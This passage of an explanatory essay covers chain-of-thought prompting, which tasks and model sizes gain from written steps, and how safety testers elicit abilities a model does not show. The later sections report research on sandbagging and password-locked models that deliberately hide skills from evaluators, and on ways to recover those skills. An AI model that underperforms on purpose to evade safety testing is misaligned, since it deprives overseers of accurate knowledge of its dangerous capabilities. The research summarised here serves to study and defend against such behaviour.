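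Researchers disagree less about distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, and the distilled version stayed well ahead no matter how many tries each model had. The stronger model's solutions can include steps that the weaker model would almost never have tried.

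How much ability prompting can recover may also depend on the kind of task. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models an elaborate set of reasoning prompts and compared the results with the same models' built-in thinking mode. In large enough models, the prompts did as well or better on arithmetic, programming and updating probabilities. They did worse on games of risk and on choosing between options whose payoffs keep changing. But these models had already received further training, so the experiment shows only what prompts can replace in a finished model.

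Nearly all of this research uses fairly small models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and much less training than the leading companies can afford. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would eventually let a model solve problems its base model can't. OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem is a reason to think it might, since nobody could find such a proof by guessing a short final answer.

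### Base models that have read reasoning traces

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model can already do, GPT-3 may not have had the same abilities in 2020, because recent base models were trained on different text.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, studied one visible sign of the difference, the word "Wait" that a reasoning model writes when it reconsiders a step. Many people had attributed this habit to reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues sampled solutions from 120 models and checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) and counted how often the word appeared.

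In Olmo-3-7B, it appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of training and 4.03 times after mid-training, when the developers added chains of thought from reasoning models. The model's score on MATH-500 also rose during mid-training, from 0.1% to 35.7%, and both changes came before any reinforcement learning. The 0.1% probably also reflects answers in the wrong form, and mid-training included other text, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the chains of thought. They may still account for part of the ability that a cue brings out in the finished base model.

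Other models show the same pattern as Olmo. The base versions of MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B write "wait" between four and five times per 1,000 tokens, and all four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it about once or twice. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use the word, and 13 of them began using it.

In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models whose output lacked the word "wait", the word stayed almost absent. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 runs. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its base model had scored low partly because of the prompt. After training, it wrote "wait" only four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. So large gains don't depend on writing "wait", and they also occur in models that show no obvious sign of having been trained on reasoning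 traces.

However, the absence of one word is weak evidence about what a model was trained on. One of the fine-tuned models learned to begin sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Reinforcement learning introduced "wait" in only one run, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Zhang and colleagues used. The model's developers describe a training stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, but do not make clear whether this included reasoning traces.

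Distillation makes this a serious problem for arguments about 2022. If learning from a stronger model's solutions can add abilities, as Yue and colleagues found, then a base model trained on many such solutions may have gained abilities in the same way. GPT-3 could not have learned from reasoning models, which did not exist in 2020. PaLM 2 and Mistral-7B, which Wang and Zhou tested, are closer to GPT-3 because they date from 2023, before the first reasoning models, although their training data may have included chains of thought written by ordinary language models. Wang and Zhou's results suggest that models of that period could already solve short, familiar problems in steps without being prompted to, but that longer or less familiar problems were often beyond them.

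A model trained only on text from before 2020 would be a much better test. Researchers could train one copy on that text alone and another on the same text plus modern reasoning traces, then sample both hundreds of times per problem, with and without "Let's think step by step". The problems would need answers that are hard to guess, such as programs that must pass many tests, and someone would have to read a sample of the successful chains to check the reasoning. If the copy trained only on old text also produced sound solutions to multi-step problems, its ability must have come from human writing, and GPT-3 could plausibly have had it too. If only the copy trained on reasoning traces produced them, the ability came from the traces.

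Giving both copies the same reinforcement learning would then test what that training adds. If the copy trained on old text started with almost no successes and still caught up, the training would have built an ability that could not be found by repeated sampling. The original GPT-3 would be the best model to test, but OpenAI has never released its parameters.

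## Which tasks and which models gain

Even if the models of 2022 already had the ability that step-by-step prompting brought out, that ability could have been broad or narrow. Kojima and colleagues hoped it was broad, but on some tasks in their experiments and in those of Wei and colleagues, writing out the steps did not help or made the results worse.

### One-step sums and common sense

The MAWPS collection of word problems has four parts. In the easiest, SingleOp, each problem takes a single operation, and PaLM solved 94.1% of them whether its exemplars gave only answers or showed the steps. With the steps, text-davinci-002's score fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. On MultiArith, the hardest part, showing the steps raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

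PaLM gained little on SingleOp partly because its score was already high. The largest LaMDA model had more room to improve, but it gained only 3 points on SingleOp from a starting score of 73.2%, while on MultiArith it rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. SingleOp problems take only one operation, so they have no intermediate result to write down.

Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered text-davinci-002's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". The official answer is "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. Kojima and colleagues count the reasoning as correct, which seems right. On another question, the model gave reasons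 for three of the five options and named all three, and the grading program took the first.

Some of the fall is therefore due to grading. But Wei and colleagues still found a drop from 79.5% to 73.5% for text-davinci-002 when they used exemplars, which show the model how to finish with one letter. PaLM gained less than 2 points. When several options are defensible, more reasoning can lead a model away from the expected answer as easily as toward it.

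### Gains that come from the answer format

A badly measured direct score can make step-by-step prompting appear to help. This happened on StrategyQA, which includes questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. When Kojima and colleagues used a closing phrase adapted to the answer format, the direct score was 12.7% and the step-by-step score was 54.8%. With the plain phrase "The answer is", the direct score was 54.3% and the step-by-step score was 52.3%.

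The plain phrase is sometimes worse. On date problems it cut the score for direct answers from 49.3% to 33.6%, which would have made step-by-step prompting look more useful than it was. A fairer comparison uses whichever phrase worked better for each method. Choosing the phrase from the test results makes all the scores slightly too high, but it doesn't favour either method much.

| Task, for text-davinci-002 | Direct answer (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Difference |
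|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 64.6 | −8.0 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 77.0 | 74.7 | −2.3 |
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 78.7 | 78.7 | 0 |
| StrategyQA | 54.3 | 54.8 | +0.5 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 58.8 | 63.7 | +4.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22.4 | 33.5 | +11.1 |
| Dates | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 |
| Three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.9 | +21.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.5 | 40.7 | +28.2 |
| Coin flips | 53.8 | 91.4 | +37.6 |
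| MultiArith | 22.7 | 79.3 | +56.6 |
| Last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |

The last-letter task had only one closing phrase. The largest gains are all on tasks where the model has to calculate or keep track of something through several steps. That is a fairly wide range of tasks, but much narrower than reasoning in general.

### From 23 hard tasks to 110 papers

Results on BIG-Bench Hard seemed to show a broader effect. For *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun, Scales and colleagues picked 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. When the examples in the prompt included worked steps, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and Codex on 17.

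However, they chose tasks that earlier models had failed, so the collection isn't a fair sample of what people ask models to do. Much of it also resembles the lower half of the table above. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that most of the collection's problems need algorithms, arithmetic or logic, even where the subject sounds different. For example, the Navigate task is labelled as spatial reasoning, but the model mainly has to count steps in each direction.

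Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Those tasks had plenty of room for improvement, so a high starting score can't explain why they gained so little.

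A survey of published results inherits the original studies' flaws, including weak baselines, so the group also ran its own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets. For the direct condition, they told the model to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early. They also adapted the grading program to each model and dataset, which should remove most of the trouble with StrategyQA. Step-by-step prompting added as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but almost nothing on most questions about common sense, language or reading.

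Thirteen of the collections tested knowledge, common sense or loosely structured reasoning, which gave 182 pairings of a collection with a model. Step-by-step prompting brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of them. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, or on its harder successor. As a crude marker of mathematics, the researchers checked whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU.

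StrategyQA and MuSR were exceptions. Scores on StrategyQA improved for 10 of the 14 models, unlike in 2022, and scores on MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries for the model to solve, improved for 6. Their designers built both to require several steps. But the steps in StrategyQA are easy to carry out once the model has found them, which may be why Sprague and colleagues count its gains as small.

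The researchers also tried to find out whether the steps help with planning a solution or with carrying it out. In one problem, Courtney said there were 48 people and Kelly said this overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to find the number that gives 48 when multiplied by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short program, then answer immediately, work through the program in steps, or pass it to a computer to run. On most tests, working through the plan in steps accounted for most of the gain, and having a plan accounted for little. Running the program on a computer usually produced better results than having the model work through it.

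This fits the computation view well. Sprague and colleagues conclude that written steps are a poor but universal substitute for a program that solves the problem exactly. Their universality matters because a program can only be used once someone or something has turned the question into a form it accepts, which is easy for GSM8K and much harder for a proof.

### Stacking blocks

Sprague's group mostly left out long plans, which other researchers had studied with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. To stack three blocks with A at the bottom and C at the top, the solver puts B on A and then C on B. A plan for twenty blocks is longer but no harder to work out.

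Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, gave models 261 problems of this kind, with stacks of up to 20 blocks. The prompts ranged from the general phrase of 2022 to worked examples of exactly this type of problem. The examples showed stacks of only two or three blocks. A program checked every plan.

| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
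| No exemplars | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples that justify each move, for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Method for building one stack from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The phrase added between 0.4 and 2 points. Stechly and colleagues conclude that steps help only when the examples closely match the question, and that models match patterns instead of learning a procedure. Their own results fit this conclusion less well than Stechly and colleagues suggest. The method for any Blocksworld problem takes all the stacks apart, then builds the new ones, which is more general than these questions require. The prompt with this method still raised GPT-4's score to 51.3%, and it clearly beat the narrower prompt with Claude 3 Opus.

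Whichever prompt they used, accuracy fell steeply once the stacks were taller than those in the examples, which is better evidence for their conclusion. Wei and colleagues saw a milder drop in 2022. Given examples with two words, PaLM correctly joined the last letters of three words 94.8% of the time, but those of four words only 63.0% of the time.

Other tasks gave mixed results. GPT-4-Turbo tracked a coin perfectly through one to four flips, the range in the original experiments, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. On nested sums such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), the phrase alone raised its score over all lengths from 24.1% to 56.1%, compared with 50.4% with worked examples, but accuracy collapsed on the longer sums.

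The researchers thought small errors adding up could not explain this collapse. Their problems could contain exactly 118 calculations that apply one of the four basic operations to two single digits, and every model they tried got all 118 right. That rules out slips in the arithmetic, but each step in a nested expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly. If a model does this correctly 97% of the time, it completes 30 steps without error only 40% of the time.

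*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found that models lost track of where the blocks were as they carried out a plan. This fits the failures on tall stacks better than the paper's other explanation, which is that the chain is linear while many planning problems require backtracking. Building a stack from the table never requires backtracking, so that can't be the reason here.

None of these models had the training that reasoning models receive. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model had to move a block in a much larger Blocksworld problem. The published summary of its thinking describes tracing the stack upwards, listing the seven blocks that had to come off first, and then making a plan. The 2024 models seemed unable to keep up this kind of procedure. However, this is only one example, so it is weak evidence of how often such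 models succeed, and the summary may leave out what the model actually wrote.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can tell how unfamiliar a problem is to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, therefore trained models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. Each puzzle asks for two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

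The model got every chain right on combinations from its training. The researchers then trained it on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, which was to move a letter twice. It always wrote the intermediate string correctly, but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. After PPLEA, for example, it should have written PLEAP. According to Zhao and colleagues, models in this situation follow the most similar combination from their training, so here the model would replace the letters and write CCYRN.

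In another test, the model had learned only to replace letters and then move one, and had to do these operations in the opposite order. It always gave the right answer but always wrote the wrong intermediate string. It had kept to the order it learned, which produces the same final result.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with other numbers of steps. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) showed similar trends. The researchers call step-by-step reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training data.

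They support this with a theorem. If the loss (a measure of error) is always between 0 and B, then with high probability

loss on new problems ≤ loss in training + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where Δ measures how far the new problems differ from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. But the loss can never exceed B, so once Δ passes one half the inequality holds whatever the model does. A combination missing from training has a Δ of 1. The theorem therefore allows the failure without predicting it, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

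In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that an early version of the study used a model with about 600,000 parameters, far too small to support conclusions about large ones. The current version partly answers this by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. Goedecke also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has gone wrong. People also do badly outside their field, and the study has no human comparison. These objections weaken the case for the word "mirage" more than they weaken the results, because a model that can't apply a familiar operation twice still has a serious gap.

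The narrow training is a more likely explanation. With only three combinations to learn, a model can do perfectly by memorising three routines, so the training doesn't require it to learn the two operations separately. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a model trains on single steps and then has to chain them. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German via French without having seen that pair.

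The basic argument is simple. A chain can end in a wrong answer only if at least one step goes wrong, so

chance of a wrong answer ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T,

where εᵢ is the chance that step i goes wrong after correct earlier steps. Ten steps that each fail 1% of the time give a wrong answer at most 10% of the time, even if the model has never seen the ten together. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for the losses used in training. When the steps in the new task differ from those in training, their bound gains an extra term for each step. That is the situation of the model that had never moved a letter for a second time, so the two sets of results are compatible. In their experiments, models trained with steps managed longer and new combinations, provided that the text kept an explicit record of the current state.

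Models vary a great deal in how well they solve problems longer than those they were trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer trained on problems of at most four steps solved problems of up to eleven. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), models trained on networks of up to 32 points could handle about 40 before their performance fell rapidly. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on longer problems as mixed, and notes that design choices such as how the model represents position make a considerable difference.

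### A threshold at 100 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues concluded that only models of around 100 billion parameters gained from step-by-step exemplars. Their detailed results for GSM8K are less clear-cut.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers only (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
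| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Step-by-step prompting tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and raised its MultiArith score from 7.3% to 73.7%. Even the 8-billion-parameter version improved there, from 4.2% to 15.8%. So even in 2022 there was no fixed size a model had to reach to benefit, although the smallest models tended to do worse with step-by-step prompting.

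The researchers read 45 of the mistakes made by the middle-sized PaLM, which has 62 billion parameters. In 20 it had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a wire 4 feet long. The middle-sized model wrote fluent steps but lost track of the units, multiplying 4 by 6 to get 24. The largest model converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

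Jason Wei, Tay and colleagues, many of them the same researchers, made such results a central example in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps in performance often come from how researchers score answers. If an answer gets no credit unless every digit is right, a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score stays near zero. With partial credit, the score tends to rise smoothly.

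Their argument suits chains of thought, because every step in a chain usually has to be right. But PaLM's results hardly show a jump anyway. Its step-by-step scores on GSM8K were 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9%, rising 26 or 27 points with each roughly eightfold increase in size. Three sizes are too few to rule out a jump somewhere between them.

The earlier claim still has substance. Anyone who had tested only the 8-billion-parameter PaLM in 2022 would have seen step-by-step prompting slightly lower its GSM8K score and had no reason to expect a 39-point gain in the largest PaLM model. A smoother measure might have helped predict the gain, but only for someone who had chosen it beforehand and knew how it translated into correct answers.

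### Code, instructions and worked solutions

Size also doesn't fully explain the gains. LaMDA with 137 billion parameters gained 8 points on GSM8K, while text-davinci-002, presumably only slightly larger, gained 31. Codex, which was trained on code, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%, the best score in the comparison and higher than that of the largest PaLM. OpenAI later listed text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned model built on that version of Codex. Programs break a task into small steps and name the intermediate results, so training on code plausibly helped these models with word problems.

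The comparison can't show whether training on code helps, because the models differed in many other ways, including the amount and quality of their other training text. Instruction tuning isn't necessary for a large gain, since PaLM had one without it. Kojima and colleagues also report large gains for the original GPT-3, which had neither instruction tuning nor Codex's extra training on code. But Boshi Wang's group saw little improvement from step-by-step examples in its early trials with the original GPT-3. A proper test would train the same model with and without code and change nothing else.

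Training on worked solutions had a clearer effect. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model did far better on GSM8K when trained to write steps than when trained to answer directly. The supposed size threshold came from later results, in 2022, on models that had to pick up the method from a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the size needed as shrinking now that developers fine-tune models for chains of thought.

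The model size needed to benefit from step-by-step reasoning has since fallen considerably. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) took open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and erased the chain of thought before the model gave its answer. Accuracy on AIME and MATH-500 fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The smallest of these models has less than a sixtieth of the parameters that Wei's group thought necessary, and the problems are much harder than those in GSM8K. Erasing the chain probably exaggerates its value somewhat, because a model trained to rely on its steps may answer worse without them than one trained to answer directly. Still, a drop of at least 52 points means that the models solved more than half of the problems with the chain intact.

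### When the phrase is no longer needed

By 2024, according to Sprague and colleagues, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps when given a reasoning problem. To measure how much the steps helped, the researchers had to tell the models not to write any. When a user added "think step by step" to an ordinary question, the model would probably have written out steps without the request.

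In *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues measured how much step-by-step prompts still helped by asking models difficult science questions many times each. Non-reasoning models improved a little on average, mostly those that didn't already work in steps. Their answers also varied more, and they sometimes got questions wrong that they answered correctly without the prompt. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took longer to respond.

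Written steps still matter. Meincke's group compared models asked to reason step by step with models that were free to do so anyway, whereas *Ceiling of a Task* compared models with and without their chains and found a very large difference. Developers have trained models to produce the steps that the request used to elicit. In a base model, a few words can still make a large difference, as the two-token opening did for Olmo-3-7B.

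## How safety testing came to look for unexpressed ability

Before releasing a model, a company may need to show that the model can't carry out a cyberattack by itself or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company can give the model such tasks and report that it fails them, but step-by-step prompting showed that a failure may be due to the prompt. Suppose MultiArith had tested a dangerous skill, and any score under 50% had counted as safe. In 2022, text-davinci-002 would have counted as safe when it answered directly, with a score of 17.7%, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its score to 78.7%.

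Underrating a model usually does little harm. In a safety test it can be the worst mistake, because the company may release the model without safeguards and users may then find a prompt that brings out the ability the test missed. Under Branwen's rule, success proves that a model has an ability but failure doesn't prove that it lacks one, so it is harder to show that a model is safe than that it is dangerous.

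### Failed attempts and tasks never attempted

In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks (standard tests) distinguish between failing a task and never trying it. In their translation experiment, GPT-3 sometimes wrote blanks or underscores instead of the English, as if for a student to fill in. They wanted testers to report scores both with and without such cases. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and writes something unrelated for the other 40, it scores 30% overall and 50% on the questions it attempted. A gap that large suggests that the prompt didn't make the task clear. The model's true ability could still be below 50%, since it may have attempted mostly the easy questions.

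They also wanted testers to use phrases like their step-splitting one on closed-ended questions, and called this "essential" for testing reasoning. Testers would first have to check each phrase on a range of tasks. Most of their advice was about getting better results from GPT-3, but they also proposed text-based games as tests of abilities such as problem solving and deception. They expected designing such games to become crucial for safety testing as AI systems became better at acting on their own.

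### From better prompts to fine-tuning

Safety testers use the term "elicitation" for the search for a model's full ability. They can start with methods that require few resources, such as rewording the prompt, and move on to ones that require more, such as further training. The more of these methods fail to bring out an ability, the less likely the model is to have it.

Two sets of instructions for testers include step-by-step prompting. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists chain-of-thought reasoning as part of the minimum that testers must allow. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells its researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, "including chain-of-thought reasoning". AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. If a model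 fails with many sensible prompts, an ordinary user is unlikely to bring out the ability by rewording a request, though a user who can make thousands of attempts or give the model tools might still succeed.

Repeated sampling covers some of those cases. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 3%, because a model that succeeded 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. A success rate of 1% would be easy to miss, since it produces 100 straight failures 37% of the time, but someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. This matters most when the user can recognise success, for example when a program either breaks into a test computer or doesn't. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends many attempts per task, scored by whether any succeeds.

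Longer thinking is harder to test exhaustively, because the tester has to decide when to stop. In a 2024 study, METR let its agents use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need. The agents' scores had levelled off by that limit. This is good evidence that more tokens alone would not have helped those agents, but it may not apply to a later model that has learned to use a long chain of thought.

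Tools usually come with a scaffold, a program that runs the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it chooses. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a typical one from AISI. At each turn the model can write private reasoning, a comment and a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and starts the next turn. If the model requests no tool, the software can tell it to continue. The input keeps the model's comments but not its private reasoning. On the computation view, dropping the reasoning could remove some of the model's ability, because an intermediate result that appears only there is gone by the next turn.

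METR's study compared the effects of training and scaffolds on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web.

| Agent | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's further training, simple scaffold | 30 |
| The same model, with more tools and a second model choosing the best of eight actions | 38 |

OpenAI's training made a far larger difference than METR's own improvements, which added a statistically insignificant 8 points. The gain from training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score is probably too low. Two publicly available agents did worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold can also lower a model's measured performance.

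The set-up still made a large difference in November 2026. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, but used alone it would have made almost a third of the test seem too hard for Astra. Some of the extra 30 points may be due to the people who adapted the set-up, much as some of the arithmetic in AI Dungeon was due to the players. That hardly matters for safety testing if someone misusing the model could adapt the set-up too, because testers need to know what people could do with the model, whether or not the ability was "already there".

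Fine-tuning goes furthest because it changes the model itself. METR recommends at least basic training in following instructions and using tools before any test of dangerous abilities. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure after prompting, but it isn't proof. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, gives some ordinary reasons why training might not bring out an ability. A model might do a task best in a way no human would, so that training it on human solutions limits its performance, or the tester may have too few examples for the training to work.

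### Skills hidden on purpose

Researchers can test whether elicitation works by trying it on a model whose ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions was often enough, and it could also unlock skills hidden behind other passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no good solutions to train on.

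In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden skills harder to recover. Alongside password-locked models, they tested a new kind made with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal signals. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering their internal signals did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill in the new kind, possibly because a program needs a long run of correct tokens, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter. Combining methods helped, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

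A later experiment shows that testers can recover a skill without learning why it was missing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This is a serious problem for testers trying to catch a deceptive model, but a much smaller one for those who only want to know how well the model can do.

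These experiments give more reason to trust fine-tuning than prompting as a way to uncover hidden abilities, but researchers had deliberately hidden the abilities they tested. A one-sentence prompt may be enough to reveal an ability that nobody tried to hide, such as text-davinci-002's arithmetic. Fine-tuning might work less well on a model that had developed its own way of hiding a skill. Fine-tuning on good solutions also requires someone who can produce them, which becomes difficult if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

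### Which failures to count

After all this work a model will still fail some tasks, and testers need a rule for interpreting those failures. METR's procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Improve the model's prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks.
2. Run it on separate test tasks.
3. Read the record of every run that fell short and find the cause.
4. If the cause has an easy fix that would work for nearly all tasks, make the fix and run the task again, or simply count the run as a success.
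5. If there is no obvious fix, and work on the practice tasks didn't help, let the failure stand.

Software bugs, ethical refusals, and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left are all easy to fix, but misunderstanding a difficult technical idea is not. Some habits fall in between, because correcting them helps on one task and hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens before it finishes.

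METR's treatment of mental arithmetic deals with a problem similar to that of 2022. METR counts trouble with sums as a real limitation only when the model can't avoid doing them mentally. If the model could have written code but didn't, METR treats that as a habit that the tester may be able to correct. By the same reasoning, a wrong multiplication doesn't show that a model can't multiply if the error came from answering at once when the model could have written the steps. METR doesn't discuss that case, but its rule that testers must allow a chain of thought has the same effect.

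METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges that counting fixable failures as successes can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 2024, METR described its categories as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. But testers still use METR's advice, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing institutes, still refers readers to METR's protocol for tests of AI agents.

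### The size of a safety margin

Users may find better methods after the test, so METR recommends adding a safety margin to the result. Its 2024 protocol shows how much difference a modest improvement can make. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks take 4 to 16, and each further level takes four times as long. Adding up the model's success rates on all the levels gives L, and the score in hours is

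H = 4ᴸ / 60.

A model that always succeeds at level 0, and succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels, has an L of 3.34 and a score of about 1.7 hours. Raising L by half a point doubles the score.

METR judged in 2024 that a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. Suppose a tester measures 42 minutes, which corresponds to an L of about 2.70. One hour corresponds to about 2.95. A new prompt that raised the success rate at a single level from 50% to 76% would take the model past one hour. If the tester thinks an improvement of that size is likely, the model already needs safeguards at 42 minutes.

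Nobody can calculate the right margin from theory. METR's failure to improve much on OpenAI's training is some evidence that a well-trained model has little unexpressed ability left to find, but METR tried only a few techniques and could not change the model's parameters freely. METR therefore asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. Its protocol phrases the standard as a question: "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?" Ideally, a second team would then try to prove the testers wrong.

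### What the policies require

The companies' written policies have moved away from fixed numbers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy's first version, from 2023, set figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general duty to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how further research would improve the model. It explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be.

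Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, doesn't mention elicitation outside the changelog. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk". A thorough investigation would have to include prompts that ask for steps, or a reasoning model's equivalent, but this is an inference from a much more general promise. The looser wording lets Anthropic adopt better methods quickly, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to point to a test and show that Anthropic fell short.

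Claims about what models can't do remain important to Anthropic's argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that misaligned models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about elicitation. Its tests are meant to approximate the most an expected adversary could get out of a model. OpenAI is to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to consider fine-tuning if it plans to release the parameters. The connection with step-by-step prompting is again an inference. The framework may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way in August.

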